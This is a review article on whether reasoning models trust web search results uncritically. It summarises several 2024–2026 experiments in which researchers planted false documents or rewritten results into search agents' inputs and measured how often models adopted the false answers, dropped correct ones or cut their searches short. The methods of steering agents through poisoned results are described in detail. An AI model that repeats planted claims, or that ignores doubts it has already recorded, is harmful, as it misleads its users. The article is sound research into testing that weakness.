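# Do Reasoning Models Trust Web Search Results Uncritically, and Do Clarifying Prompts Change This?

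## What it means for a reasoning model to trust a search result

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, made the type widely known, and other examples include o3, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Most current reasoning models can also search the web, often several times within one chain of thought. The pages they find vary greatly in quality. Some are false, some are out of date, and some exist mainly to attract clicks. A model could check this material against its source's reputation and what it learned in training, or it could simply repeat it. Researchers have run many experiments to find out which happens. They have also tested the effect of clarifying prompts, which are added text that tells the model how far to trust its results, how to check them or what setting it is in.

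The experiments measure a model's trust in search results by how often its final answer follows what a search returned, and whether that frequency drops when the source is poor or the model already has the right answer. Prompt injection, in which attackers hide commands in web pages to take control of a model, is a different problem with different defences. Ordinary bad content is wrong but contains no commands.

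### From o1 to models that search

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI (2024) presented o1-preview as the first of a series of models that spend longer thinking before they respond. According to the company, training taught these models to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes. A model in the series solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for the older GPT-4o. The habit of catching mistakes gives some reason to hope that such a model would also catch a bad search result, although a false date on a website looks just like a true one, without the contradiction that an algebra error produces on the page.

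o1 itself could not search. The preview had no web browsing, and developers who reached it through OpenAI's programming interface could not connect it to outside tools either. The full version followed on December 5, 2024, the date of the OpenAI post reproduced in TechRadar's *ChatGPT o1 goes live and promises to solve all our science*, and Neowin reported from the launch stream that the o1 team was still working on browsing. Some users found a way round this. In an undated forum post, *Unable to use o1 after running a web search*, a ChatGPT user describes letting GPT-4o or o3-mini fetch recent documentation and then switching to o1 to reason about it, so that o1 worked on results it had never asked for.

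OpenAI began adding search to its reasoning models in 2025. On January 31 OpenAI (2025) added it to o3-mini as an "early prototype". In February OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) described a research tool built on an early version of o3 and tuned for browsing. On April 16 OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini, its first reasoning models able to combine every tool in ChatGPT, and they replaced o1 in the menu for most paying users. As far as the announcements show, o1 never had a search tool in ChatGPT. Evidence about o1 therefore comes from tests in which researchers supplied the text or the tool, and evidence about search in ordinary use comes from o1's successors. Those models are soon replaced too, as o3 is no longer in ChatGPT and OpenAI now recommends GPT-6.2 Astra in its documentation for questions that need several sources.

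Academic groups had also been connecting reasoning models to search. *Search-o1* (2025), a research framework and not an OpenAI product despite its name, let reasoning models look things up in the middle of a chain of thought and added a module for reasoning over the retrieved documents. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) summarises its purpose as making up for missing knowledge. This assumes that the document is more reliable than what the model learned in training, which is often true.

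Users and developers can partly control how much a model reasons before it answers through a setting called reasoning effort, which is usually low, medium or high. Some models also have a thinking mode, which turns the written chain of thought on or off, so researchers can compare the same model with and without it. The text of the chain of thought is called the reasoning trace. Some developers publish it in full and others only in summary. In ChatGPT's deep research tool, a second model, a specially prompted o3-mini, writes the summary that users see.

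### One search turn

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its experiments with a question about who is chancellor of Germany. A model may be able to answer this from stored knowledge, which is what it can produce from its training without searching (papers call it parametric knowledge). A search agent is a model that decides what to search for, reads the results and may search again. It first has to decide whether to search at all, and in OpenAI's current interface the model decides this based on the request.

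If the model searches, it writes a query. A search engine ranks pages against that query and returns some of them. In Yang and colleagues' set-up, each search returns up to five results, each with a title, an address and some text. The software adds these results to the model's context, the text the model reads as it works. The model then reasons over them and either answers or takes another step. OpenAI's reasoning models can open a page in full, look for a phrase within it, or run a new search. The final answer links to the pages it cites.

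*Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) sets the loop out formally. At step *k* the model has a context, ctx(*k*), and produces an output y(*k*), which consists of a stretch of reasoning and an action. The action is to search, to answer or to summarise. After a search the context becomes

ctx(*k*+1) = ctx(*k*) + y(*k*) + info(*k*)

where info(*k*) is whatever the search returned, and the plus signs mean only that one text follows another. No term stands for reliability. A figure from a national statistics office and a figure from an anonymous forum enter the context in the same way, and any difference in how the model treats them has to come from the reasoning. After a summary, the summary replaces the whole earlier context. If it keeps a claim and drops the address it came from, later steps have nothing left to check.

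A check could happen at several points. The first is the ranking, before the model reads anything. OpenAI says ranking in ChatGPT search is designed to help users find "reliable, relevant information". A developer can also restrict the search to up to 100 approved sites, or block up to 100. The sample code in OpenAI's documentation, for a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide, allows five medical sites and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Once results arrive, the model can look at the address and date, compare the claim with its stored knowledge and the other results, or search for a second source. It can also say in its answer that the evidence is thin.

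Nothing in the search loop requires a model to judge whether a source is credible. The site filter is optional. Citations show where a claim came from, which helps a reader who follows the link, but a model can cite a page it never examined critically. An earlier version of OpenAI's documentation contrasted non-reasoning models, which pass along what the search tool returns, with reasoning models, which analyse the results and decide whether to keep looking. However, a model could analyse results thoroughly for an answer while doing very little to assess their credibility. One of OpenAI's sample prompts tells the model to "Prioritize reliable, up-to-date sources" and lists what counts as one. Developers would have less need of a clarifying prompt like this if the model could be relied on to prioritize such sources anyway.

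Training might teach a model to check its sources, but only indirectly. For deep research, OpenAI had a reasoning model grade responses against known correct answers or rubrics. Checking a source improves the grade when failing to check would have produced a wrong answer. If most of the pages behind the training questions were reliable, a model would have scored nearly full marks just by reading them carefully.

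### Deferring, weighing, abstaining and warning

Suppose the results for the chancellor question all name Olaf Scholz, who left office in 2025. A model that defers answers "Olaf Scholz". A model that weighs its sources takes into account that the pages date from 2023, or that the government's own site gives another name, and bases its answer on that. These are source cues, meaning anything other than the claim itself that bears on reliability, such as the address, the style or a rating. A model can also abstain, telling the user that there is not enough reliable information to answer. Or it can warn, giving an answer but adding that the results conflict or that the source is weak.

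A model may weigh its sources at length in its reasoning trace but express none of its doubt to the user, who then cannot tell the answer from plain deference. It may also defer to a source and warn the user about it in the same sentence, which would be enough for many readers. Models can also fail to abstain when they should. On BBQ, a test of social bias, OpenAI found that its deep research model chose the correct answer 95% of the time when the question had a clear one, but only 63% of the time when the question was ambiguous and the correct answer was "Unknown". A model built for web research thus often gave an answer when it should have said it did not know, but this is only suggestive because BBQ does not test search.

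Most experiments measure deference because it is the easiest to count. Researchers plant a false answer in the search results and check whether the model gives it as its answer. The adoption rate is how often it does. Yang and colleagues count only the cases in which the planted answer appeared in something the search returned. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions the model answers correctly without search, which they define as at least two correct answers in three attempts. For web search with plausible falsehoods, they found an average adoption rate of 68.0% and an average override rate of 56.4% across 14 models.

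### When deferring is the right thing to do

Those numbers are high, but they do not show whether the models behaved badly. People give a model a search tool because its stored knowledge is incomplete and goes out of date, and the tool would be pointless if the model always overruled the results. A short calculation shows when a model should trust a result over its own knowledge.

Let *p* be the probability that the model's stored answer to a question is right, and *r* the probability that the source is right. Assume that the two err independently, and that errors are spread evenly over many wrong answers, so that no particular mistake is especially tempting. The model and the source now disagree. Either the model is right and the source wrong, which has probability *p*(1−*r*), or the source is right and the model wrong, with probability (1−*p*)*r*, or both are wrong. The odds of the model's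 answer against the source's are therefore

*p*(1−*r*) to (1−*p*)*r*.

The first quantity is larger when *p* − *pr* exceeds *r* − *pr*, or simply when *p* exceeds *r*. The model should keep its own answer if it is more reliable than the source on that question, and otherwise accept the source's answer.

If a model is 90% reliable on a question and a source that disagrees with it is 80% reliable, the odds in favor of the model's answer are 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.18 to 0.08. Assuming one of them is right, the model's answer has about a 69% chance of being correct. If the model is 60% reliable and the source is 95% reliable, the odds are 0.03 to 0.38 and that chance falls to about 7%, so it would be foolish for the model to insist on its stored answer. Allowing for the possibility that both are wrong changes little. In the first case, the model is right about 64% of the time, the source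 29%, and neither 7%. When the two reliabilities are close, neither answer deserves much confidence, and the most useful response is to report both.

*p* and *r* are hard for a model to judge because they depend on the particular question. A model may know German politics well and still have a low *p* on the current chancellor, because the office can change hands after its training ends. Its *p* should stay close to 1 on the first animal to orbit the Earth (Laika, a dog). Similarly, a news site can have a high *r* on elections and a low one on medicine.

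Agreement among search results is stronger evidence when the sources are independent. Suppose two sources, each 80% reliable, give the same answer, a model that is 90% reliable gives a different one, and there are ten equally likely wrong answers. Independent sources would rarely make the same mistake, so the probability that the model's answer is correct drops from 69% with one source to about 5% with two. But web pages copy from one another, and if the second page merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 69%. Whether counting results is a good policy therefore depends on where the pages got their information, which is seldom clear from the text of a result.

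Yang and colleagues rewrote real search results so that the false value fitted naturally into the text, and a model cannot directly tell that *r* has dropped to zero for that one question. Some of the adoption they measured therefore reflects a sensible default applied in an artificial situation. The override rate is more informative because it covers only questions with a fairly high *p*. Even so, a model that gets two answers out of three right may have a true *p* of 0.7, in which case it should follow a source with an *r* of 0.9. A better sign of uncritical trust is an adoption rate that hardly changes when the source gets worse or the model's own knowledge gets better.

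### Research on knowledge conflicts before reasoning models

A knowledge conflict occurs when a search result contradicts a model's stored knowledge or another result. Researchers studied these conflicts several years before o1, usually by placing a contradictory passage in the prompt of a model that neither searched nor reasoned at length. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name, a method called entity substitution. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an example in which the guardian of the gates of heaven is changed from Saint Peter to Mary Quant, a British fashion designer. Models of the time often kept the answer they had learned, in up to 75% of cases on one set of news questions. Jian Xie and colleagues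 objected that such passages were incoherent, so they had a language model write whole passages supporting the false answer. One claims that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cites a government website and a royal palace as evidence. Models accepted false answers much more readily from passages like this. When shown several passages at once, they often preferred the ones that agreed with their stored answer.

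Kortukov and colleagues kept only the questions that each model got wrong, then gave it a real document containing the right answer. The three models in their main results, all small by present standards, repeated their original wrong answer in between 0.1% and 6.2% of cases across models and question sets. In roughly a fifth of cases they switched to a different wrong answer, which is a failure of reading more than of trust. They were more likely to repeat the original wrong answer when it also appeared somewhere in the document. Models' resistance to correction was therefore largely a product of odd test passages, and with realistic text they mostly followed the document.

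Two studies from 2024 come closer to measuring scrutiny. In ClashEval, a benchmark that pairs questions with altered documents, models relied on a false passage more when they were less confident in their own answer, and less when the false value was further from the truth. This is roughly what they should do based on the comparison of *p* with *r*, although they still gave up many correct answers. Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein tested which real web pages swayed models' answers to contested questions. A page's relevance to the question mattered a lot, while scientific references and a neutral tone, which people tend to treat as signs of credibility, mattered little. None of this work tested reasoning models, so later experiments are needed to show whether a long chain of thought changes the results.

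In nearly all of these studies, the task was to answer a question from a passage. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, showed how much the results depend on the task. They first established what a model believed by asking each question in several wordings and keeping only consistent answers. They then paired each belief with a passage that agreed with it, a plausible passage that contradicted it and an implausible passage that contradicted it. If a model believed that debris from an asteroid impact had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradicting passage attributed them to the pull of Mars's gravity and the implausible one to a dance party. They used the same passages for each task.

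Contradiction made little difference when models had to copy a sentence out of the passage. When they had to answer from the passage alone, all six did worse if it contradicted their beliefs, and GPT-5.2 showed the widest gap, about 31 points between agreeing and implausible passages. When they had to ignore the passage and answer from their own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. In both tasks, GPT-5.2 was influenced by the source it had been told not to use. Changing the strength of the instruction shifted the scores but not the overall pattern. The low score with plausible contradictions shows that a believable passage made the model change an answer it had been giving consistently, even when told to disregard the passage. The new answer was not necessarily false, since many of the plausible alternatives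 came from datasets in which both answers have real support. In web search, models usually get no instruction to rely only on the results or only on their own knowledge.

Sun and colleagues also found that conflict affects models when they grade answers, which matters because many later experiments use one model to grade another. In one example, a passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil for treating toothache at home. The answer repeated this advice, as the task required, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. Over 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with a human grader was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, while two humans reached 0.90. Yang and colleagues gave their grader the narrower task of deciding whether the planted value appears in the final answer, and it matched the majority human label in 98.5% of the 200 cases they audited.

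## Experiments that plant false answers in search results

Yang and colleagues ran the most detailed test of what models do with a false search result. They used 418 factual questions from FreshQA, a question set that labels each answer by how fast it changes. In the April 21, 2026 version, 147 of these questions had answers that never change, 127 had answers that change slowly, and 144 had answers that change fast. They tested 14 models from the GPT, Gemini, Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek and Muse families, most of them smaller and cheaper than their makers' best. Each model attempted every question three times without search and three times with each kind of false answer.

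### How the false answers got into the results

The models wrote their own search queries and searched the live web through Tavily, a commercial service. Before the results reached them, another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rewrote the titles and text to state a false answer that the researchers had chosen in advance for each question. If no result had information about the answer, GPT-5.6-Luna added the false one to the most relevant result. Unrelated results and all page domains stayed the same, so a page from a national newspaper still appeared under that newspaper's address. The models' instructions gave the date and described the search tool, with no hint that its results might be wrong.

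According to the paper's appendix, the rewritten results for every search had to contain the false answer, and the software removed every trace of the correct one that it could detect. A model that searched again using different words therefore got the false answer again. It could avoid the false answer only by relying on stored knowledge or by abstaining. Comparing sources, as a careful person would, would have made the false answer look better supported.

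### Confusable, unrelated and fictitious answers

Each question had three false answers, which the researchers tested separately. A confusable answer is a real value that was once correct or is easily mistaken for the correct one, such as Olaf Scholz for the German chancellor. An unrelated answer is the correct answer to a different FreshQA question, such as "11" for the chancellor. A fictitious answer is an invented name, such as Teslan Fengrave, or an absurd number or date, such as 54543 for the year 1971.

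| Kind of false answer | Example | Mean adoption rate | Mean override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusable | Olaf Scholz | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Unrelated | 11 | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Fictitious | Teslan Fengrave | 36.9% | 26.8% |

The models repeated "11" less readily than "Olaf Scholz", so they did check answers in some way. They seem to have checked mainly whether the answer was the right type of thing, since a number cannot be a chancellor but "Teslan Fengrave" looks like a name. Adopting an invented name is sometimes reasonable, because a new chancellor may have taken office in the months since a model's training ended. It is harder to defend on questions that the model had been answering correctly, where the models still gave the fictitious answer about a quarter of the time.

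The same paper tests models with a code executor that returns wrong results for arithmetic problems. The models adopted 35.5% of the wrong results, and the override rate was 33.5%, even though they solved 85.3% of the problems unaided. They answered 54.7% of the search questions correctly unaided.

### Which models and which facts

For confusable answers, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rates, with 41.1% adoption and 21.3% override. GPT-5.4-nano had the highest, with 83.4% and 76.4%. Models that knew more of the answers generally adopted fewer false ones. The two Qwen models tested both with and without thinking mode adopted fewer false answers with it on.

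A model's own knowledge only partly explains its adoption rate. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each answered about 67% of the questions correctly without search, yet their adoption rates were 72.0% and 44.0%. Part of this 28-point gap arises because the adoption rate excludes runs in which the model never received the false answer. GPT-5.4-mini received it in 71% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in about 94%, presumably because GPT-5.4-mini more often answered without searching. Across all runs, GPT-5.4-mini gave the false answer in 51% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 41%, a gap of 10 points.

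Models adopted the false answer more often for facts that change faster. Pooled across models, the rate was 59.7% for answers that never change, 66.1% for those that change slowly and 76.6% for those that change fast. This pattern mostly reflects what the models knew. On questions they answered correctly without search, the override rates were nearly equal, at 53.9%, 53.6% and 56.1%. A model that took its own reliability into account would give up a correct answer about a permanent fact much less readily than one about a current officeholder.

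The clearest example is a question about the first animal to orbit the Earth. Without search, all 14 models answered Laika. After reading the altered results, several answered Albert II, a monkey that flew to space in 1949 but did not go into orbit.

The average is flat, but the models differed widely. Gemini 3.7 Flash had a higher override rate on fast-changing facts (34.4%) than on permanent ones (17.4%), as one would want. GPT-5.4-nano showed the opposite pattern, with 66.1% on fast-changing facts and 86.3% on permanent ones. It may have searched for permanent facts mainly when it was unsure of them, but it still rarely kept its own answer after a search contradicted it.

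### Harder questions and stronger models

Models might defer more readily on simple questions, since the search results state the whole answer. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test of three open-weight models on 60 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset in which each answer takes two to four linked steps to reach. The adoption rate averaged 58.9% and the override rate 47.3%, a little lower than in the main experiment, but with so few questions and models the difference may not be meaningful.

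The researchers also gave 90 of the FreshQA questions to four stronger models, using confusable answers only.

| Model | Correct without search | Received the false answer | Adoption rate | Override rate | Gave the false answer, as a share of all 90 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 83.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9% | 60.0% | 59.3% | 33.3% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6% | 72.2% | 49.2% | 40.0% | 36% |
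| Grok 4.6 | 70.0% | 100.0% | 48.9% | 34.9% | 49% |

All four models gave the false answer about half the time when they received it. Their override rates were clearly below the main experiment's 56.4% average, but they still abandoned more than a third of the answers they had just given correctly. The estimates are rough. Each model had only one attempt without search, so a lucky guess counted as knowledge, and the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. The test does not include OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

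The last column multiplies exposure by adoption to give the share of all questions on which a model repeated the false answer. The models rank differently on this measure than on adoption rate alone. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest adoption rate of the four, but it received the false answer on only 60% of the questions and repeated it no more often than Claude Opus 4.8. The share of all questions is more useful for estimating how often a model will be wrong, while the adoption rate is more useful for judging how a model handles a result once it has one.

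### How much of this is overreliance?

The override rate is stronger evidence of overreliance than the adoption rate, but it still overstates the problem for several reasons.

A model can get at least two of three attempts at a question right by luck. The chance of this is 50% if its true success rate on the question is 50%, and 78% if its true success rate is 70%. Some of the "known" answers were therefore close to guesses, and a well-calibrated model would often give them up when search results contradicted them.

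Selection adds to this because a model that is confident in its answer may not search, so it never receives the false result and the question is left out of the override rate. The remaining questions are more likely to be ones on which the model was less confident. This matters most for models that often skipped the search, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4-mini, and hardly at all for Grok 4.6, which received the false answer every time.

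The search results were also unanimous, which should persuade even a confident model in some circumstances. Suppose a model is 99% sure of its answer, but two independent sources, each 80% reliable, agree on a different one. If there are ten equally likely wrong answers, the probability that the model is right falls to about 38%, and it should adopt the sources' answer. But if there is only one plausible wrong answer, so that every source that errs gives it, the model still has an 86% chance of being right and should keep its answer.

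The confusable answers are closer to the second case, because out-of-date pages would all name Olaf Scholz. Five pages naming him are therefore much weaker evidence than five independent reports. A good reasoner would ask whether the sources could share a mistake. The models could have asked this even without a correct page in the results, because it depends only on what the false answer is and how old the pages are.

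The 56.4% figure therefore overstates how often models show bad judgment, and nobody has worked out what the figure would be for a perfectly calibrated model. Stronger evidence of overreliance is that override rates were about the same for permanent and changing facts, and that the rate for fictitious answers was 26.8%. Neither finding shows what models do when the correct answer is also available, as it usually is on the web.

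### When true pages remain available

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested models on four fictional worlds generated by GPT-5, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites about laws, companies and people that do not exist. This was meant to keep models from relying on stored knowledge. Shah and Ozgur also removed any question that GPT-5 could answer without tools in at least two of four tries, which left 587 questions. In the adversarial condition, one false article, written for the topic of the question, appeared at the top of the first set of ten results. The models could search and read for up to 100 rounds, and every true article remained available.

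One question asks for the maximum penalty per violation under the Agent Accountability Act, an invented law. At least four articles give the figure as $2.5 million. The planted article gives $8.7 million, cites a nonexistent study, and calls the lower figure a common misreading. A model that searched once more and compared the pages would find four sources that contradict the planted article.

| Model | Accuracy without the planted article | Accuracy with it | Relative fall |
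|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 72% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 65% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 86% |

This experiment tested o1 directly, using a search tool that the researchers supplied, and o1 did badly. Its successors started with higher accuracy but also lost most of their correct answers, even though the prompt told the models to be skeptical and to compare several sources where possible. They made almost no extra effort when the sources conflicted. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls without the planted article and 6.61 with it. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including truthful ones, and still gave the false answer of $8.7 million. The models also still reported high confidence, although most of their answers were now wrong.

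These figures measure accuracy, so they include wrong answers that had nothing to do with the planted article. GPT-5 was already wrong on about a third of the questions without it. Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right in either condition, so their results can't be used to judge trust. People using the same search interface answered 98% of a sample of 50 questions correctly without the planted article and 93% with it, which shows that the pages contained enough information to reject the false claim. The comparison does not show how much better people are than the models, because people had a more explicit warning. They had read that the world was synthetic and that some articles might be "plausible but false".

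*DRNoise* (2026) is a benchmark of 100 research tasks. In one task, the model has to find which supplier held a current safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document states the answer, Brindle Components, so the model has to work it out from directories, certificates and delivery records. Two separate sets of records lead to it. The researchers then added one short trade-publication review that names another supplier, Orison Fabrication.

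Four models solved 82% to 96% of the tasks without the false document. With it, Gemini 3.5 Flash fell to 26.0%, GPT-5.4 to 15.7%, and MiMo v2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash to 1.0% each. The models switched to the planted answer on 72.6% to 98.1% of the tasks they had solved without the document. This rate resembles the override rate, except that the models' earlier correct answers came from reading records, not from memory. The models had no reason to think those records had changed.

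In runs with the false document, GPT-5.4 stopped searching too early, even though every run also retrieved at least one truthful record. The average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of runs that retrieved a complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%. When the researchers put all the records into the prompt along with the false document, GPT-5.4 answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly. Given all the records, it could therefore solve at least 59 of the 68 tasks on which it had switched to the planted answer.

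A simple model shows how an agent that reasons perfectly could still fail in this way. Suppose that disproving the false document takes *m* further steps of reading, and that before each step the agent has a probability *s* of stopping and accepting the claim. It completes all the steps with probability (1−*s*)^*m*, and so it gives the false answer with probability

1 − (1−*s*)^*m*.

With *s* = 0.3 and *m* = 4, this comes to 76%. Without the false document, the agent has no reason to stop early, so it solves every task. With it, allowing more searches would not help, because the agent stops long before it reaches the limit. The researchers did not estimate *s* or *m* from real runs, and early stopping is not the whole explanation. In two of the three runs they examined closely, GPT-5.4 gave the planted answer after seeing records that disproved it.

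The benchmark favours the false answer, which is stated outright, while the true one has to be assembled. On the open web, someone has usually stated the true answer too. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that gave the correct answer directly, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 12% to 63%, and the share of originally solved tasks on which it switched to the planted answer fell from 84.0% to 35.8%. The results with the report are probably a better guide to ordinary factual questions. The more extreme results apply to research in which the answer has to be assembled, such as checking a supplier or a company's accounts.

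### Wrong, misleading and merely irrelevant results

Other benchmarks find smaller effects because they mix different problems together. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on tasks that remained solvable even though the tools sometimes failed, cut off their output, padded it with irrelevant text, or returned erroneous or misleading content. On multi-step search questions, o3's score fell from 0.46 to 0.35 and GPT-5.2's from 0.49 to 0.37, a loss of about a quarter each. DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 0.21 without the noise and 0.22 with it. Unreliable tools hurt most models, but a model can lose points because a search failed as well as because it believed something false, so the benchmark gives no adoption rate to compare with those of Yang and colleagues.

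Models can go wrong even when every search result is true. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote benchmark questions so that the answers changed, then planted factual documents that answered the rewritten versions. The search agents were still asked the original questions. Across 12 model-benchmark pairs, accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by as much as 17.3, and in every pair some answers came from the planted documents. The effect was stronger when the planted text looked more like an answer. Some apparent trust in false information may therefore be a failure to check whether a passage answers the question. But false documents reduce accuracy much more, so this failure can explain only part of their effect.

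### One false document in a long report

Deep research tools write long reports from many sources, so a single bad source might have little influence. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested this on 100 research tasks. For each task, they chose a false conclusion and generated documents that supported it. They added these documents to the search results of two open-source research frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running with three models. They also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed it, not if it only mentioned or quoted it. No report adopted the false conclusion without the planted documents, but an average of 54.7% did with one document.

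Neither adding more planted documents nor changing their position made a consistent difference. Adoption was 66.2% when they came at the front of the search results, 65.5% when they were spread through the results and 64.5% when they came at the back. This counts against Shah and Ozgur's suggestion that models rely too heavily on whatever ranks first, which they made after testing their false article only in the top position. Whether a planted document appears in the results at all seems to matter more than where it ranks. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) found a similar pattern in a simulation of social networks made up of AI agents. With one fabricated document among ten search results, models accepted the false claim 88.1% of the time, which left little room for more documents to raise the rate. With five or more, they accepted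 it at least 98.0% of the time.

Before the experiment, Zhu and colleagues had five models with search access check each document, and kept only those that all five classified as misleading. Three of the five, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro, then ran the research frameworks, and when writing reports they often endorsed the false conclusions of documents they had classified as misleading.

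## Experiments that vary the quality of the source

Most of the experiments so far put false answers on respectable-looking pages that gave a model no reason to doubt them. Other experiments vary the source, for example by putting a figure in an encyclopedia entry or in fan fiction. A model that checks its sources should treat the two differently.

### The SMeL Test

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test* (Synthetic Media Literacy Test), gave models documents in the style of seven kinds of source. GPT-4o wrote imitations of Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, the story site fanfiction.net, and rambling, conspiratorial texts with no author or publisher. Each document carried its supposed web address, or "Unknown" for the unattributed texts.

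The documents describe US government agencies, crimes and natural disasters that do not exist. In one example, the Britannica entry lists the budget of an invented disability institute as $11 billion. In the fan fiction version, a character remembers reading that the budget was $9.5 billion. As in Shah and Ozgur's fictional worlds, a model can't use stored knowledge to check invented facts, so it can only judge the source. Because the facts are invented, researchers can also generate a new test if the old one leaks into training data.

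The models did not search. They received the documents in the prompt, mixed with irrelevant web pages, and did three tasks:

- **Ignoring a dubious source.** One bad document contains the answer to a question, and no other document does. The model should say "I don't know".
- **Resolving a contradiction.** A good document and a bad one give slightly different numbers. The model should give the good document's number.
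- **Filtering a summary.** A good document and a bad one contain different facts about the same subject. The model should write a summary that leaves out the bad document's fact.

The prompt for every task included an instruction to evaluate the quality of the sources and "discard those that are less trustworthy". The table gives error rates for 4chan, fan fiction and unattributed text, the three least reliable kinds of source.

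| Model | Bad source alone | Good source contradicts it | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.2–100.0% | 1.3–8.0%, and 27.7% for one pair | 40.7–56.2% |
| o4-mini | 95.8–99.7% | 1.3–7.2% | 23.7–41.5% |
| o3-mini | 98.2–99.7% | 1.3–7.7% | 14.0–43.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3–71.3% | 2.7–16.0% | 4.7–24.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3–99.8% | 10.2–28.3% | 19.7–45.7% |

o3 used a bad source almost every time it was the only one with an answer, but nearly always gave the good source's number when the two disagreed. The exception was when Wikipedia was paired with an unattributed text, and o3 made errors on 27.7% of questions. Ahdritz and Kleiman do not explain this result. o4-mini and o3-mini made errors on only 3.2% and 4.0% of the same questions, so it may be specific to one model or one run.

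o3 could therefore tell good sources from bad ones. The order of its preferences was also sensible, and other models shared it. They were most easily misled by Reddit, which is the least bad of the four unreliable sources, and usually least by 4chan and the unattributed texts. Some models were also swayed by position. Llama models favoured whichever document came first and GPT-4o often favoured the later one, while o3-mini was mostly unaffected.

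### Choosing a source and declining to answer

A model that can pick the better of two sources may still fail to abstain when its only source is bad, because abstaining requires a minimum standard for sources, not just a way to compare them.

Suppose that a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs *c*, and "I don't know" is worth 0. If a source is right with probability *r*, repeating its answer is worth *r* − *c*(1−*r*) on average. The model should therefore answer only when

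*r* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, a model should repeat a source's answer only when the source is more than 50% reliable. If the penalty is four times the reward, the source has to be more than 80% reliable. If there is no penalty, the threshold is zero, and the model should repeat even a very poor source because it might be right. Training that rewards correct answers and treats wrong answers and abstentions alike would encourage models to do this. Ahdritz and Kleiman did not test whether training is the cause, but o3's results are what one would expect from a model that ranks sources well but has almost no threshold for repeating them.

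The prompt may also have contributed. It told the model to discard the "less trustworthy" sources, which makes most sense when there are several to compare, but only one document in this task was relevant. The model also had to give only the answer, so it could not add that the figure came from fan fiction. In ordinary use, a warning like that might be the most helpful response. The 99–100% result shows that o3 rarely abstains under these rules, but it does not show how often o3 would present fan fiction as fact if it could add a warning.

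Failures on the summary task are harder to excuse, because the model had a good document to write from and could leave out the dubious fact without admitting ignorance. Even so, o3 included the bad document's fact in roughly half of its summaries. It did so more often than GPT-4o for every pairing with 4chan, fan fiction or unattributed text, although it had been much better than GPT-4o at resolving contradictions in almost every case. The likely reason is that the facts in the summary task did not conflict, so the model could include a fact found in only one source without having to decide which source was better.

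Rates were even higher when the bad source was Reddit, ranging from 60.8% to 86.7% for o3. These cases are less clearly errors, since a Reddit post about a disaster may well be accurate. Another language model graded the summaries, so the exact percentages depend partly on its grading.

Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained far more often than the others when its only source was bad. It may be better at recognizing bad sources, or it may just abstain more readily in general. The test can't fully separate these explanations because it never provides Britannica as the only source. The source did affect Gemini's answers, but in an odd way, since it repeated 37.3% of answers from 4chan and 71.3% from fan fiction, which is openly fictional.

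A test with real news articles suggests that general caution is part of the explanation. Ahdritz and Kleiman matched 413 pairs of articles on the same events from 2016 and 2017, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site. They inserted into each pair a contradiction about a trivial detail, such as the color of a politician's shirt, so that no model could already know the answer. GPT-4o made errors on 28.8% of the questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 24.0%, compared with averages of 20.3% and 9.3% with the invented documents. o3-mini made the fewest errors. The articles in each pair had similar styles, which probably made the task harder.

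Gemini answered "I don't know" to 22% of these questions, which accounts for nearly all of its errors. When the researchers asked why, it usually replied that the documents conflicted and that the Reuters one was more trustworthy. This is the opposite of o3's failure, since Gemini compared the sources correctly but abstained instead of using the comparison to choose an answer. Abstaining is much less harmful than repeating a falsehood, and it is not clearly a mistake on a matter like shirt color, where an unreliable site has no obvious reason to lie.

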